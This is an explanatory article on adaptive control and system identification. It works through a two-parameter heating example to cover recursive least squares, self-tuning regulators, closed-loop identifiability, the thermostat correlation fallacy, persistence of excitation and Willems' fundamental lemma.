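# Adaptive control and system identification: learning to control a system whose dynamics are unknown

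## Plants, controllers and learning a system from its inputs and outputs

Adaptive control is the branch of control engineering that studies controllers that change their own settings during operation, because nobody knows the system well enough to fix the settings beforehand. System identification, a closely related field, builds a mathematical model of a system from records of its inputs and outputs. Both fields grew up around aircraft, paper mills and ships, but they share a problem that arises whenever someone has to control a system without knowing how it responds. They must learn how it responds by controlling it, usually while it keeps running.

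Engineers call the system under control the *plant*, whether it is a motor, a power grid or an economy. In a room with an electric heater, the room is the plant, the heater's power is the *input* (what the controller can set), and the temperature is the *output* (what someone measures and wants near a target). A window left open on a cold night is a *disturbance*, because it affects the output but the controller cannot set it. Similarly, a central bank sets an interest rate and watches inflation, with the economy as the plant and a jump in the oil price as a disturbance. The comparison is an old one. Athans (1972) explained the control of an uncertain plant in a journal of economic measurement, in *The Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Stochastic Control Problem*.

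A heater on a timer runs in *open loop*, because its input follows a schedule whatever the temperature does. A central bank that announced five years of interest rates and stuck to them would also be running in open loop. A thermostat *closes the loop* by computing the input from the measured output, which engineers call *feedback*. An open-loop schedule is only as good as its author's knowledge of the plant and of future disturbances. Feedback can work even when the designer's knowledge is quite incomplete, since it corrects errors that nobody foresaw, but it can also do harm if the reaction is too strong.

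### A plant with two unknown constants

Much of the theory already shows up in a plant that fits on one line:

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + e(t+1)

Here t counts time steps, y(t) is the output's distance from its target, and u(t) is the input's departure from its usual setting. The last term, e(t+1), is random noise that has average zero and cannot be predicted from the past. The true values are a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, and the controller starts without them. Åström, one of the field's founders, uses the same plant in his lectures *Adaptive Control* (2020), with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. His a has the opposite sign because he writes that term on the left side of the equation.

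The constant a measures persistence. If the room is one degree too warm and the heater stays at its usual setting, 0.9 of that degree remains after one step, 0.81 after two, and less than half after seven. The constant b measures how strongly the input acts. One extra unit of power adds half a degree by the next step. Because the effects add up, keeping that extra unit on eventually raises the temperature by b/(1 − a) = 5 degrees. For a central bank, b would be negative if higher rates lower inflation, and a would describe how long a burst of inflation lasts when the bank does nothing.

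Someone who knew both constants could choose the input that cancels the predictable part of the next output:

u(t) = −(a/b)·y(t) = −1.8·y(t)

Only the noise then remains in the output, which has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with about 1.15 without control. Engineers call this *minimum variance control*. If an arbitrary gain g replaces 1.8, so that u(t) = −g·y(t), the closed loop becomes y(t+1) = (0.9 − 0.5g)·y(t) + e(t+1), which is stable only for g between −0.2 and 3.8. Within that range, a gain other than 1.8 makes the output vary more. Outside it, deviations grow and can wreck the plant. At g = 4, for example, each deviation comes back with the opposite sign and 10 percent larger.

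### How an estimator learns a and b

An estimator stores its current guesses as â and b̂. At each step, it computes a *prediction* of the next output, â·y(t) + b̂·u(t). When the real output arrives, it subtracts the prediction to get the *prediction error*. It then makes a *correction*, shifting the guesses in a direction that would have made the error smaller.

The standard way to decide on the size and direction of the correction comes from least squares, the method Gauss applied to the orbit of Ceres. Given a whole record of data, least squares selects the â and b̂ for which the sum of all squared prediction errors is smallest. To write the answer compactly, let φ(k) be the column of the two numbers y(k) and u(k), let θ̂ be the column of the two guesses â and b̂, and let the superscript ᵀ turn a column into a row, so that φ(k)ᵀθ̂ is just the prediction. Then

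θ̂ = [Σ φ(k)φ(k)ᵀ]⁻¹ · Σ φ(k)·y(k+1)

where both sums run over every step k in the record. The bracket is a two-by-two matrix that captures how much each signal varied and how far the two moved together. The formula works only if this matrix has an inverse, and it has none when the input was the same multiple of the output throughout. Even for plants that really are linear, the amount of data needed can in the worst case grow exponentially with the plant's dimension, a result that Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, cite in their tutorial of October 2026.

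A controller in operation cannot very well redo the whole sum at each step. *Recursive least squares* gets to the same answer by updating the previous one:

K(t) = P(t)φ(t) / [1 + φ(t)ᵀP(t)φ(t)]

θ̂(t+1) = θ̂(t) + K(t)·[y(t+1) − φ(t)ᵀθ̂(t)]

P(t+1) = P(t) − K(t)φ(t)ᵀP(t)

The middle line is the correction: new guess equals old guess plus K(t) times the prediction error. K(t) is a column of two numbers that divides the blame for the error between â and b̂. P(t) is a two-by-two matrix of remaining uncertainty, large in directions where the data have so far revealed little. The user has to supply starting values, and Åström starts from guesses of zero with 100 on the diagonal of P and zeros elsewhere, which amounts to admitting near-total ignorance. (A common variant discounts old data, for plants that change.)

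Two steps worked by hand show what P is for. With no noise and with the output and input both starting at 1, the prediction is 0, the real output is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, and the correction moves both guesses to about 0.70. These guesses reproduce the observation almost perfectly, but both are wrong, because one observation fixed the sum of a and b and left their difference open. The uncertainty in P has accordingly dropped from 100 to about 0.5 in the direction of the sum but is still 100 in the direction of the difference. If the next input is −1.4, the prediction is again 0 and the output is 0.56. The whole correction now goes into the difference, giving â = 0.896 and b̂ = 0.497.

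Noise makes estimating b much slower. If the input varies at random with variance 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the typical error in b̂ after 100 steps is about 0.05. Reducing the error to 0.003, as in the noiseless example, would take nearly 28,000 steps.

### From estimates to control

*Indirect* adaptive control estimates the plant and then computes the controller from the estimates. For this plant the computation is one division, g = â/b̂. In the example, it gives a gain of 1 after the first step and 1.80 after the second, which is almost exactly the ideal value. The gain becomes very large if b̂ gets close to zero, so Åström calls dividing by b̂ "very bad".

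*Direct* adaptive control adjusts the controller itself and never computes a model of the plant. The classic recipe is the MIT rule of 1958: change each controller setting in proportion to the current error times the sensitivity of that error to the setting, with the sign that makes the error shrink. Applied to the example, it becomes

g(t+1) = g(t) + γ·y(t+1)·y(t)

where γ is a small positive step size. This is easy to read. If successive outputs tend to have the same sign, the controller is too timid and g rises. If they tend to alternate, it is overreacting and g falls. On average the adjustment stops at g = 1.8, where successive outputs are uncorrelated. The rule needs the sign of b, but the size of b disappears into γ. What it lacks is any guarantee of stability. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, recount that the MIT rule can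 destabilise a loop when the adjustment lags behind the measured error, and that this led to adjustment rules built around a stability proof.

The direct route learns only the gain, which is all the controller needs, but that gain suits only the objective it was learned for. A model lets the operator redesign the controller when the target or the penalty on the input changes, and check predictions against new data before trusting them.

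The self-tuning regulator, the best-known adaptive controller of the 1970s, can control a plant well even when its model of the plant is wrong. Åström (1975), in *Self-Tuning Regulators*, works through the simplest version by hand. The designer sets b to 1 instead of estimating it, and the regulator fits a by least squares and uses the estimate as its gain. On the plant above, where b is really 0.5, the estimate can settle only at 1.8. This is twice the true value of a, but it is exactly the right gain because the error in a compensates for the error in b. Åström and Wittenmark (1973), in *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, had proved a much more general result, which they found "somewhat surprising": if the estimates converge, the resulting controller is the minimum variance controller that full knowledge of the plant would have given, even when correlated noise biases the estimates. Convergence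 was an important assumption of the theorem, and the guess for b also has to have the right sign and be more than half the true value.

Self-tuning regulators rest on *certainty equivalence*, which means that the controller acts as if its current estimates were the true values. Åström credits the term to the economist Herbert Simon. Some kinds of uncertainty don't change the best gain. Noise, for instance, simply adds to the output, so the best gain for the example is 1.8 however large the noise is. Uncertainty about b does matter, because b multiplies the input, so a larger input makes the outcome less certain. A certainty-equivalent controller doesn't account for this. With b̂ = 0.1 it would apply a gain of 9, and each deviation would come back 3.6 times as large. It also doesn't choose inputs to help it learn about the system, an approach Alexander Feldbaum had called for in 1960.

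According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, all adaptive control is based on certainty equivalence. Estimating and controlling at the same time makes the closed loop nonlinear even when the plant is linear, so true optimality is usually unattainable. Designers therefore seek a stable solution first, then accurate estimates and good performance.

The alternative to learning is a *robust* controller, a fixed one chosen to work acceptably on every plant in some range. Suppose the designer knows only that a lies between 0.8 and 1.0 and b between 0.2 and 2. A gain of about 0.82 gives the best worst case, shrinking deviations by at least 16 percent per step on every plant in the range. On the true plant it gives an output variance about 32 percent above the minimum. That is a modest increase given that b is uncertain by a factor of ten, and a fixed controller avoids everything that can go wrong in an estimator.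 Adaptation is therefore justified only when the range is too wide for any one gain. If a were 1.1 and b either 0.5 or −0.5, stability would require a gain between 0.2 and 4.2 in the first case and between −4.2 and −0.2 in the second. No fixed gain stabilises both plants, so the controller has to learn which one it is controlling.

Schoellig and colleagues describe a middle course in which the designer estimates the plant, bounds the error in the estimates, and treats the effect of that error as an extra disturbance. In the example, this disturbance is (a − â)·y(t) + (b − b̂)·u(t). When the bounds are tight, a certainty-equivalent design has a guaranteed limit on how far it falls short of the optimum, but when they are loose, the designer uses robust methods.

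### From autopilots to machine learning

The first adaptive controllers were autopilots. Fast aircraft respond very differently at different speeds and altitudes, so a fixed controller that suits one condition may fail in another. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), US Air Force studies established in 1956 that a self-adjusting system was feasible in theory, and tests on F-94 and F-101 aircraft followed. *Proceedings Of The Self Adaptive Flight Control Systems Symposium* (Gregory, 1959) collected the state of the art from a two-day meeting in January 1959. The system used in the X-15 rocket plane flew 65 times, starting in December 1961. It raised its gain until the loop began to oscillate, then held the oscillation below a set size, without estimating a model of the aircraft. NASA reported that the system gave nearly the same response in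 almost all aerodynamic conditions without accurate prior knowledge of the aerodynamics, but that pilot commands could lower the gain at bad moments. An X-15 with this system crashed in 1967.

In 1958 Rudolf Kalman proposed the indirect route, in which the controller estimates the plant's parameters at each sampling instant and then computes the control law that settles fastest. He had a special-purpose computer built for it, digital on the outside and analogue inside, but by Åström's account the regulator never worked. Fifteen years later, Åström and Wittenmark's self-tuning regulator worked. The simple version took about 30 lines of FORTRAN, and by 1975 Åström could list a paper machine, an ore crusher and a supertanker among its uses. A computer in Lund controlled the crusher in Kiruna, 1,400 kilometres away in the far north of Sweden, through a home-made modem, and production rose by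 15 percent.

Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that pattern-recognition researchers in the 1960s used much the same gradient corrections as the MIT rule, and that by 1992 Richard Sutton and colleagues were describing reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and reward, as direct adaptive optimal control. Schoellig and colleagues survey the use of machine learning in control as of October 2026, after a decade of dedicated conference sessions with 182 papers. Neural networks and other flexible models now take the place of a and b, or supplement a model from known physics, but the split between indirect and direct methods remains. Most of the work they review learns offline, from data gathered before the controller goes into service. They list learning continually during operation, while keeping guarantees of stability and safety, as an open problem.

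## Identifiability: when data can determine a system's dynamics

After one step of the worked example, the estimator had the sum of a and b but not their difference, and the second step determined both. In other cases, some ambiguity remains no matter how much data of the same kind is collected. A plant's parameters are *identifiable* if only one set of values is consistent with unlimited data of the given kind. The same plant can therefore be identifiable from one experiment and not from another.

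This definition combines two properties that Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković treat separately in *Identifiability and informative experiments in open and closed-loop identification*. The first, global identifiability, depends only on the equations. Each set of parameter values gives a formula for predicting the next output from past inputs and outputs, and a model structure is globally identifiable at a set of values if no other set gives the same formula. The example is globally identifiable at any a and b, because two predictions of the form a·y(t) + b·u(t) that agree for every possible y and u must have the same a and b.

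The other property, informativeness, concerns the experiment. Data are *informative* for a model structure if the predictions of any two different prediction formulas in the structure have a mean squared difference greater than zero on those data. If the structure is identifiable, the data are informative, and the true plant is among the models, then only the true parameter values minimise the expected squared prediction error.

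Finite data also limits the precision of the estimates. With N samples, the covariance of the errors in â and b̂ is roughly the noise variance times the inverse of Σ φφᵀ, the matrix in the least-squares formula. This matrix grows in proportion to N. If the structure or the experiment fails its test, the matrix has no inverse, however large N is. If the matrix is barely invertible, the parameters are identifiable in theory, but the estimates may still be too imprecise to use.

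### A feedback loop that hides the plant

Suppose the controller in the example uses a gain of 1, so that u(t) = −y(t). The loop becomes

y(t+1) = (a − b)·y(t) + e(t+1) = 0.4·y(t) + e(t+1)

A million steps of data would determine only the difference between the two parameters, 0.4, to about three decimals. The pairs (1.4, 1.0) and (0.4, 0) fit exactly as well as the true pair (0.9, 0.5), even though the input has no effect in the system with parameters (0.4, 0). Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström give the same example in general form in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (1976) and point out that knowing the controller's gain does not help.

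Both of these models predict the recorded data as well as the true one, but using one to choose a new gain can make control worse. A certainty-equivalent design based on (1.4, 1.0) computes a gain of 1.4, which happens to improve on the gain of 1. The same design based on (0.5, 0.1) computes a gain of 5. With that gain, each deviation on the true plant would be followed by one with the opposite sign and 1.6 times as large.

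One solution is to collect some of the data with a different gain. With u(t) = −0.5·y(t), the data give a − 0.5b = 0.65. Subtracting a − b = 0.4 leaves 0.5b = 0.25, so b = 0.5 and a = 0.9. The gains should be far apart, though. With 100 steps at each gain, the typical error in b̂ is about 0.24. With gains of 1 and 0.9, it would be about 1.3, and reducing it to 0.24 would take about 29 times as much data.

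The operator can also leave the gain alone and add an external test signal r(t), so that u(t) = −y(t) + r(t). The loop is then

y(t+1) = 0.4·y(t) + 0.5·r(t) + e(t+1)

and since r varies independently of y, its coefficient gives b directly. If r is random with a standard deviation of 0.25, then 200 steps bring the typical error in b̂ down to about 0.14, while the output variance rises by only 6 percent. The signal has to vary enough, but random noise passed through a simple filter always does, according to Bombois, Scorletti and colleagues, in *Least costly identification experiment for control*. For plants with several inputs, Bazanella, Gevers and Miskovic (2010), in *Closed-loop identication of MIMO systems*, found that not every reference signal needs a test signal of its own.

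Knowing either parameter from another source also lets the data determine the other. For example, if a is known to be 0.9, then a − b = 0.4 gives b = 0.5. *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026) generalises the case of a known b to plants with many state variables, where this knowledge also reduces the information needed from the data.

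### When the controller is complex enough

Some loops can be identified without a test signal or a change of gain. How the false models arise shows which loops these are. The controller's equation, u(t) + y(t) = 0, holds exactly at every step, so adding a multiple of it to the plant's equation doesn't change any predictions. For example, adding 0.5·(u + y) to 0.9y + 0.5u gives 1.4y + 1.0u, the false model (1.4, 1.0).

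This trick fails if the controller's equation contains a term for which the model has no room. Suppose the controller also reacts a little to the previous output, u(t) = −y(t) − 0.2·y(t−1). The loop is now

y(t+1) = (a − b)·y(t) − 0.2b·y(t−1) + e(t+1)

with coefficients 0.4 and −0.1, and the −0.1 can only mean that b = 0.5. The extra term doesn't even make control worse (the output variance falls very slightly), but the information arrives slowly. After 200 steps, the typical error in b̂ is still about 0.35.

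Bombois and colleagues state the general condition. It covers several model structures, including the *ARX* structure (autoregressive with an external input):

y(t) + a₁y(t−1) + … + a_na·y(t−na) = b₀u(t−nk) + … + b_nb·u(t−nk−nb) + e(t)

Here na is the number of past outputs in the model, nk is the delay before an input first acts, and nb is the number of further past inputs that matter. The controller is linear and fixed. It looks back nx steps at the outputs and ny steps at its own earlier inputs. Without a test signal, the experiment is informative if and only if

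nx + nk > na or ny > nb

In the example, na = 1, nb = 0 and nk = 1, and the controller u(t) = −y(t) has nx = ny = 0. The condition requires 1 > 1 or 0 > 0, so it fails. The extra term raises nx to 1, and the condition then holds because 2 > 1.

The condition assumes that the user knows na, nb and nk exactly, which Bombois and colleagues call their only really restrictive assumption. If the plant might also depend on y(t−1) directly, na is 2 and the condition fails again. The coefficients 0.4 and −0.1 could then belong entirely to the plant, and the input could have no effect. Gustavsson and colleagues show that data from such an experiment cannot be used to tell whether this is the case. Claiming that the parameters were identifiable therefore requires prior knowledge of the plant.

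Even when the condition is met, collecting enough data can take a long time. In a simulation by Bombois and colleagues, with a fourth-order plant and a fairly elaborate controller, it took 4,901 samples of normal operation to get a model precise enough for the redesign they wanted, or 5,897 after allowing for errors in the initial guesses.

### Products and hidden modes

Some parameters cannot be identified because of the model's structure, and no experiment of the same kind can change that. Suppose b is the product of two constants, the heater's watts per unit on the dial and the room's degrees per watt. Dial and thermometer readings determine the product, 0.5, but not its factors, because 1 × 0.5 and 2 × 0.25 predict the same temperatures. Finding the factors requires measuring one of them, for instance with a power meter. You don't need to know them separately to control the room from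 the dial.

A *mode* that the input cannot reach is a nastier case. A mode is a component of the plant's behaviour that shrinks or grows at its own rate, as deviations in the example shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step. If the plant has a second mode with factor p, and the input doesn't affect it, the relation between input and output (leaving out noise) can be written

y(t+1) = (0.9 + p)·y(t) − 0.9p·y(t−1) + 0.5·u(t) − 0.5p·u(t−1)

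If the system starts from rest, the factor containing p cancels in this equation, and the response to any given input does not depend on p. A richer input therefore doesn't help identify p. Gevers and colleagues show that in a second-order model this cancellation makes the information matrix (the inverse of the error covariance, up to the factor N) singular. But random disturbances sometimes excite a mode that the input cannot. In the ARMAX structure, which adds a model of correlated noise to ARX, the parameters can stay identifiable as long as the noise excites that mode.

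If |p| < 1, the hidden mode dies away and ignoring it does little harm. If |p| > 1, any disturbance that reaches the mode will grow, and no controller using this input can stop it. An experiment that began at rest, with nothing disturbing the mode, would not have revealed it.

### Friedman's thermostat

A good thermostat keeps the indoor temperature steady by running the furnace hard on a cold night and hardly at all on a mild one. Fuel use and indoor temperature therefore show almost no correlation, so heating seems to have no effect to someone who knows only those two measurements.

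Economists associate the example with Milton Friedman, who in *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003) compared US inflation after the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room that finally had a thermostat. While the velocity of money (how often it changes hands) was rising, the Federal Reserve held money growth to 3.2 percent a year, and when velocity fell, it let money grow by 7.5 percent a year. Inflation stayed low throughout. Friedman credited the Fed with good control, but a careless reader could conclude from the same figures that money has no effect on prices.

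The statistical point is older. *The Correlation between Targets and Instruments* (Peston, 1972) credits it to John Kareken and Robert Solow, who objected to Friedman in 1963 that if monetary policy worked perfectly, changes in money would be uncorrelated with economic activity. Peston worked through the point on a plant very like the one in the heating example. In that example, the ideal gain of 1.8 leaves only noise in the next output, so the input is uncorrelated with that output. At a gain of 1, the correlation is −0.4. Heating warms the room, but extra heating tends to come before a colder-than-usual room because the controller heats when the room is cold and cold persists. At a gain of 2.5, the correlation is +0.35. The plant is the same in all three cases, and Peston concluded that the correlation "throws no light on the effectiveness of policy".

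More data would not help. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller that keeps adjusting its action until the error disappears. The action had a correlation of 0.002 with the variable it directly controlled and −0.999 with the disturbance, to which it was connected only through that variable. Measuring the disturbance also helps less than one might hope. In a version of the thermostat example that the blogger Patrick Durusau quotes, a driver uses the gas pedal to hold a steady speed over hills. Adding the hills to the regression doesn't recover the pedal's effect, because the pedal position varies with the slope, and the remaining variation in pedal position is mostly the driver's forecasting errors.

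As with any uninformative loop, the remedy is to introduce independent variation. When Kennaway let the target vary independently of the disturbance, the correlation between the action and the controlled variable rose to 0.72. A central bank can't vary its target so casually, and its past record can mislead. Goldfeld and Blinder (1972), in *Some Implications of Endogenous Stabilization Policy*, showed that in simple regressions an authority that stabilises well will typically seem to have little influence on national income, while an ineffective one will seem to have a lot.

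### What can still be controlled

Controlling a system often requires less information than identifying it. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2023) starts from the set of all systems that could have produced the data. The data are informative for a control objective if some single controller achieves that objective for every system in the set, whether or not the data determine which system is the real one.

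In the example, the data collected under u(t) = −y(t) are consistent with every plant for which a − b = 0.4. A new gain g would multiply deviations by 0.4 + (1 − g)·b at each step, and since b could be anything, only g = 1 is certain to be stable. Without further knowledge, data from one fixed gain can therefore establish stability only for that gain.

A little prior knowledge helps a lot. If a is known to lie between 0.8 and 1.0, the data then imply that b lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A gain of 1.8 now shrinks deviations by at least 92 percent per step on every remaining plant, even though neither constant is known exactly. Without the data, and with b anywhere between 0.2 and 2, the best guarantee was 16 percent. *Weak and Strong Data Informativity with Structural Priors for System Analysis* (2026) develops the same idea for larger systems and examines which properties hold for every system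 that fits both the data and the known structure.

Under u(t) = −1.8·y(t), every plant with a = 1.8b fits the data, and the ideal gain is 1.8 for all of them except the one with b = 0. The data therefore determine the ideal gain without determining a or b, which is why the self-tuning regulator could set b to 1 and still work. The data no longer determine the best gain if the aim becomes to minimise y(t+1)² + 0.25·u(t)², which penalises input. The best gain is then 0.9 for the true plant but 1.44 for the plant (1.8, 1.0), which fits the data equally well. Van Waarde and colleagues likewise find that stabilising a plant requires less informative data than controlling it optimally.

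Closed-loop data can even be better than open-loop data. Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, assume that the identifiability conditions hold and that the true plant is among the models. Under these assumptions, the best data for minimum variance control come from a loop that already runs the ideal controller. Since that controller isn't known in advance, they propose collecting part of the data in open loop, using it to design a controller, and collecting the rest with the designed controller running. Given enough data, this works better than running the whole experiment in open loop.

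How much identification control requires also depends on what the controller measures. It requires the least when the controller measures the plant's entire state, meaning every variable needed to predict what happens next. *Data informativity* (2019) shows that when the controller measures only some outputs, guaranteed stabilisation requires data that uniquely determine both how the state evolves by itself and how the outputs depend on the state.

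## Persistence of excitation: how varied the inputs must be

Even an identifiable plant can take a very long time to identify, and an adaptive controller has to keep learning for as long as it runs. To do so, it needs signals that repeatedly test every combination of the parameters, without long gaps. Engineers call this condition *persistence of excitation*.

Let φ(t) be the *regressor*, the column of measured signals that multiply the unknown parameters (y and u in the heating example). In continuous time, the standard definition, as Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning*, give it, requires positive numbers T, k₁ and k₂ such that, for every starting time t ≥ 0,

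k₁·I ≤ ∫ φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≤ k₂·I

where the integral runs from t to t + T and I is the identity matrix. To read this geometrically, choose any direction in parameter space, in the form of a column v of length 1. Multiplying the integral by vᵀ on the left and v on the right gives ∫ (vᵀφ)² dτ, the energy of the regressor in that direction, and the definition says that this energy lies between k₁ and k₂. If the estimates are wrong along v, the prediction errors are proportional to vᵀφ. The lower bound therefore guarantees that an error in any direction will show up in the predictions within T time units, no matter when one starts looking. The upper bound only rules out signals that grow without limit.

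### A constant input and a sinusoid

Consider a plant in continuous time,

dy/dt + c·y = b·u

with c = 0.1 and b = 0.5, which is roughly the heated room again. If u stays at 1, the temperature settles at b/c = 5. From then on dy/dt is zero, and the data reveal only the ratio b/c. The false pair c = 0.2, b = 1.0 fits just as well as the true one. (The initial rise towards 5 does depend on c, but that information comes once and nothing renews it.)

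Adding a slow sinusoid makes the input u = 1 + sin(0.1t). On the true plant, the temperature then swings 3.5 degrees either side of its average and lags the input by 45 degrees of phase. The false pair predicts a swing of 4.5 degrees and a lag of 27 degrees of phase, so the data rule it out. The sinusoid alone would have been enough, since the lag determines c and the size of the swing then determines b.

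The regressor here consists of −y and u. Over one full cycle, about 63 time units, its energy is about 15 in the weakest direction and 2,040 in the strongest, so it meets the definition of persistent excitation. The weakest direction is nearly the same as the one the constant input left untested, in which b and c grow together in a five-to-one ratio.

### Counting frequencies

The plant's response to each sinusoid in the input gives two numbers, a size and a lag, while its response to a constant gives one. A plant with n poles and m − 1 zeros has a differential equation with n unknown coefficients on the output side and m on the input side. Identifying these n + m coefficients therefore takes n + m *spectral lines*, where a sinusoid counts as two (at plus and minus its frequency) and a constant as one. For the first-order plant, n = m = 1, so one sinusoid is enough.

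This is because an error in the coefficients goes unnoticed at a given frequency only if a certain polynomial, of degree at most n + m − 1, is zero there. Such a polynomial can be zero at n + m points only if it is zero everywhere, and then the error must also be zero, as long as no pole cancels a zero.

In *model reference* adaptive control, the controller adjusts itself until the plant follows the output of a chosen reference model. Boyd and Sastry (1986), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Parameter Convergence in Adaptive Control*, proved that the controller's parameters converge exponentially to their correct values if and only if the reference signal has at least as many spectral lines as there are unknown parameters. Designers choose the reference signal, so they can check this condition in advance more easily than earlier versions, which applied to signals inside the nonlinear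 adaptive loop.

Simulations by Cao and colleagues agree with the count. Their third-order plant has six unknown constants. One sinusoid as input gave two independent equations for these constants, while three sinusoids brought all six estimates within about 0.04 of the true values after 30 seconds.

An input can have enough lines and still be a poor choice. A sinusoid a hundred times faster than the one above also has two lines, but the temperature would swing by only 0.05 degrees. Doubling c would change the phase lag from 89.4 degrees to 88.9, a difference that a little measurement noise would hide.

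### Why the estimates converge exponentially

A simple continuous-time estimator changes its guesses at a rate of −γφ times the prediction error, where γ is a small positive constant. If θ̃ is the column of errors in the guesses and there is no noise, the prediction error is φᵀθ̃, and so

dθ̃/dt = −γ·φφᵀθ̃

d|θ̃|²/dt = −2γ·(φᵀθ̃)²

The length of the parameter error θ̃ never grows, but it shrinks only while the regressor has a component along θ̃. If γ is small, θ̃ barely changes over a window of length T, so the lower bound in the definition implies that |θ̃|² falls by at least about 2γk₁|θ̃|² in each window. Since this is a fixed fraction of the remaining squared error, the error converges to zero exponentially. Convergence can still be slow. For example, with the constant plus the sinusoid, errors in the weakest direction take about 135 times as long to halve as errors in the strongest.

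If the excitation fades, the parameter estimates are no longer guaranteed to converge to their true values. For a single parameter, the remaining error is the initial error times exp(−γ∫φ²dτ), so the estimate stops short of the true value if the integral of φ² over all time is finite. With noise, the errors shrink exponentially only until they are about as small as the noise allows. After that, only averaging over more data reduces them further.

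### When only some directions are excited

A large plant in normal operation often excites some directions and not others. Cao and colleagues define *partial persistent excitation* by replacing the identity matrix in both bounds with a projection onto the excited directions. Every periodic regressor satisfies this weaker condition. Without noise, their estimate converges exponentially in the excited directions and stays at its prior value in the rest.

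Boyd and Sastry had already shown that when an ordinary adaptive controller has N parameters and there are only k < N spectral lines in the input, the parameters approach a set of dimension N − k. Every point in this set gives the right response at the k frequencies, and the parameters need not settle at any one of them.

Least squares that discounts old data can do worse. In an unexcited direction, discounting removes old information and no new information replaces it, so the estimator's uncertainty matrix grows exponentially and even slight noise can shift the estimate a lot. Cao and colleagues point out that with noise the estimates may not even stay bounded. Their method first identifies the excited directions from the data, though they concede that this may be impossible to do accurately when the noise is large. They also let several estimators pool their results over a network, which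 recovers all the parameters if each direction is excited at one or more of the estimators.

### Good control quiets the signals

Regulation reduces the variation that identification depends on. In the discrete-time example, minimum variance control removes about four-fifths of the variance in the room temperature. Suppose b is known and only a has to be estimated from the variation in y. After 100 steps, the typical error in a is about 0.04 without control and 0.10 with ideal control. Reaching the same precision under ideal control takes more than five times as much data.

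Good control does not need correct parameters either, as the self-tuning regulator showed. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues, 2021) restates the standard stability theorem, which guarantees that the tracking error goes to zero but only that the parameter errors stay bounded. The adjustment rule multiplies the tracking error by the regressor, so learning stops when tracking becomes perfect, whether or not the parameters are right. The remaining parameter errors do no harm while conditions stay the same, but without persistent excitation they can lead to *bursting*, a sudden instability after a long quiet period. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) lists bursting among the reasons practitioners are right to distrust adaptive control.

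One compromise is to add a test signal and let it fade slowly. If its variance falls in proportion to 1/√t, the disturbance it adds to the output tends to zero, yet its total energy still grows without limit, in proportion to √t, and the estimates can keep improving. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace a framework for the adaptive optimal control of noisy plants, developed from 1991 onwards, to this kind of diminishing excitation. However, convergence is no longer exponential, and a controller that excites the plant less and less will also be slow to detect changes in the plant.

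### One record in place of a model

A recording of the plant can replace a model if the input is varied enough. Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues (2005) asked when the windows of length L in one long record are enough to build every length-L window the plant could produce. Their answer uses a discrete-time form of persistence of excitation. A single input is persistently exciting of order K if no fixed weighted sum of K consecutive values (with weights not all zero) equals zero throughout the record. A constant has order 1 and no higher, because each value minus the previous one is zero. In a long enough record, a sinusoid has order 2 and a sum of k sinusoids of different frequencies has order 2k, matching the number of spectral lines.

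Suppose the plant is linear, has a state described by n numbers, and is *controllable*, meaning that inputs can steer its state anywhere. If the input is persistently exciting of order n + L, the possible records of length L are exactly the weighted sums of length-L windows from the data. This result is called *Willems' fundamental lemma*.

For example, if the heated room starts from rest and there is no noise, the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, which are persistently exciting of order 3, produce the outputs 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.45. One window of length 2 in this record has output 0 and input 1, followed by output 0.5. Another has output 0.5 and input 0, followed by output 0.45. Subtracting 1.8 times the first window from twice the second gives output 1 and input −1.8, followed by output 0. So −1.8 is the ideal control input when the output is 1, and finding it didn't require computing a or b.

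With one input, the record must have at least 2(n + L) − 1 steps, which is five here. Schoellig and colleagues simulated a vehicle that had to reach a goal on flat ground, using windows of 4 past and 20 future steps. Once the record reached the 51 samples given by the formula, the controller behaved exactly like one with a perfect model, and more data made no difference. On bumpy ground with noisy measurements, it needed more data and some error remained. Schoellig and colleagues also note that several short records can together meet the condition even if none does alone, which helps when a plant is unstable and can't safely run for long.

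For a given plant, the condition is stricter than necessary. Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025), in *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma*, give an example with two state variables in which the input 1, 0, 0 produces fully informative data without being persistently exciting of the required order. But they prove that an input works for every controllable plant of the given dimension, from every starting state, if and only if it meets the condition. Since the plant is unknown during identification, that seems the right standard for an input chosen in advance. An input adapted to the outputs as they come in can work with less excitation. *A note on input signal generators* (2026) adds that if the input's order of excitation is below L, the data fail from every starting state, while if it is between L and n + L, they generally work from some starting states but not others.

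These are all yes-or-no tests, and real data rarely fail them exactly because a little noise makes almost any matrix invertible. *A quantitative and constructive proof of Willems' Fundamental Lemma and its implications* (Berberich, Iannelli and colleagues, 2022) replaces the test with a measure of how strongly the input excites each direction, and derives a lower bound on how strongly the resulting data excite each direction. This is closer to the k₁ of the original definition and more useful in practice.

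### How many samples it takes

Recent work asks how much data achieves a given precision with a given confidence. Ito and Proutiere (2026), in *Optimal Centered Active Excitation in Linear System Identification*, consider a stable plant x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t), where x is a column of n state variables, all of them measured, B is known, and w is noise with variance 1 in each variable. The task is to estimate the matrix A with inputs that have average zero and limited power. To keep the probability of an error larger than ε below δ, when ε is small, the number of samples has to be proportional to

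(log(1/δ) + n) / (ε²·λ)

where λ is the variance of the state in its least varied direction, under the best input that the power limit allows. No method with zero-mean inputs can improve on this by more than a constant factor, and Ito and Proutiere give one that achieves it.

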